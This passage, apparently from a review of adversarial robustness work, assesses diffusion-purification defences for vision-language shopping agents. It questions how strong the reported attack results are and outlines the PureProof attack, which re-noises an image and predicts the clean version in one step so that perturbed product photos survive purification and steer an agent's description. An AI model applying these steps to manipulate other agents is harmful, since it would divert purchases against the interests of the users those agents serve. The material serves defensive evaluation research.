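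The paper calls the diffusion purifiers' adaptive scores upper bounds because the attacker's gradient has to pass through the denoiser on every tile that covers the photo, and through new noise at every step. The attack also averaged only two noise draws at each of its 60 steps, so it ran the purifier 120 times for each perturbation, compared with 4,000 times in *ADBM*'s attack on DiffPure. Because more noise makes a two-draw gradient less reliable, part of the stronger setting's 80.8% may reflect a weaker attack rather than a better defense.

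The experimenters' checks had mixed results. Using eight draws per step instead of two at the end of a longer attack changed little. On 20 pages, extending the attack to 180 steps and adding a restart lowered Divide-and-Conquer's score only from 97.5% to 95.0%. But the starting score was far above the 57.5% in the main test, so this check covered mostly attacks that had failed. The same extension lowered the score for the fixed noise level from 95.0% to 80.0%, which suggests that 60 steps had not been enough.

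A check for masked gradients tested Divide-and-Conquer on ten pages at several perturbation budgets. Its accuracy was 70% at both 8/255 and 16/255, 75% at 24/255, and still 30% at 128/255. At the largest budget, an attacker could make the photo look like a faint picture of the requested product, although the real product would still be on the page. Athalye and colleagues list accuracy that stays flat as the budget grows as one of the warning signs of masked gradients, but ten pages are too few to tell whether the gradients are masked here.

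Each agent that visits the page purifies the seller's perturbed photo with new noise, so the same photo gets many chances to fool an agent. The seller profits from each diverted purchase and doesn't need to fool every visitor. For this attacker, the average success rate is therefore a better measure than the worst case over many draws.

### PureProof: preparing for a purifier without seeing it

Between the unaware attacker and the fully informed one is an attacker who merely suspects that the model has a diffusion purifier. *PureProof* (2026) presents an attack for this situation. It doesn't need access to the target model, and aims to make the model describe an image of the attacker's choice. At each step, the attack does the following:

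1. Add a random amount of noise to the current image.
2. Have a diffusion model predict the clean image in a single step.
3. Add noise to that prediction again.

The attack aims to make the CLIP embedding of the attacker's image highly similar to that of the target image. It simulates purification with a single prediction, which favors changes that survive purification. This also avoids a long chain of denoising steps, which *PureProof* identifies as the source of heavy computation and unstable gradients in earlier attacks on purified classifiers. The simulation resembles Lee and Kim's shortened purifier, reduced to one step.

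According to *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, the targets included Qwen3-VL-8B behind DiffPure and GDMP, on ImageNet photographs. Those tests did not cover tiled purification of web pages. Still, an attacker using the method can prepare for diffusion as well as JPEG without knowing exactly which purifier is in use. The 85.0% on shop pages was measured on perturbations prepared only for ordinary web processing, so it may not hold against sellers who expect a diffusion purifier.
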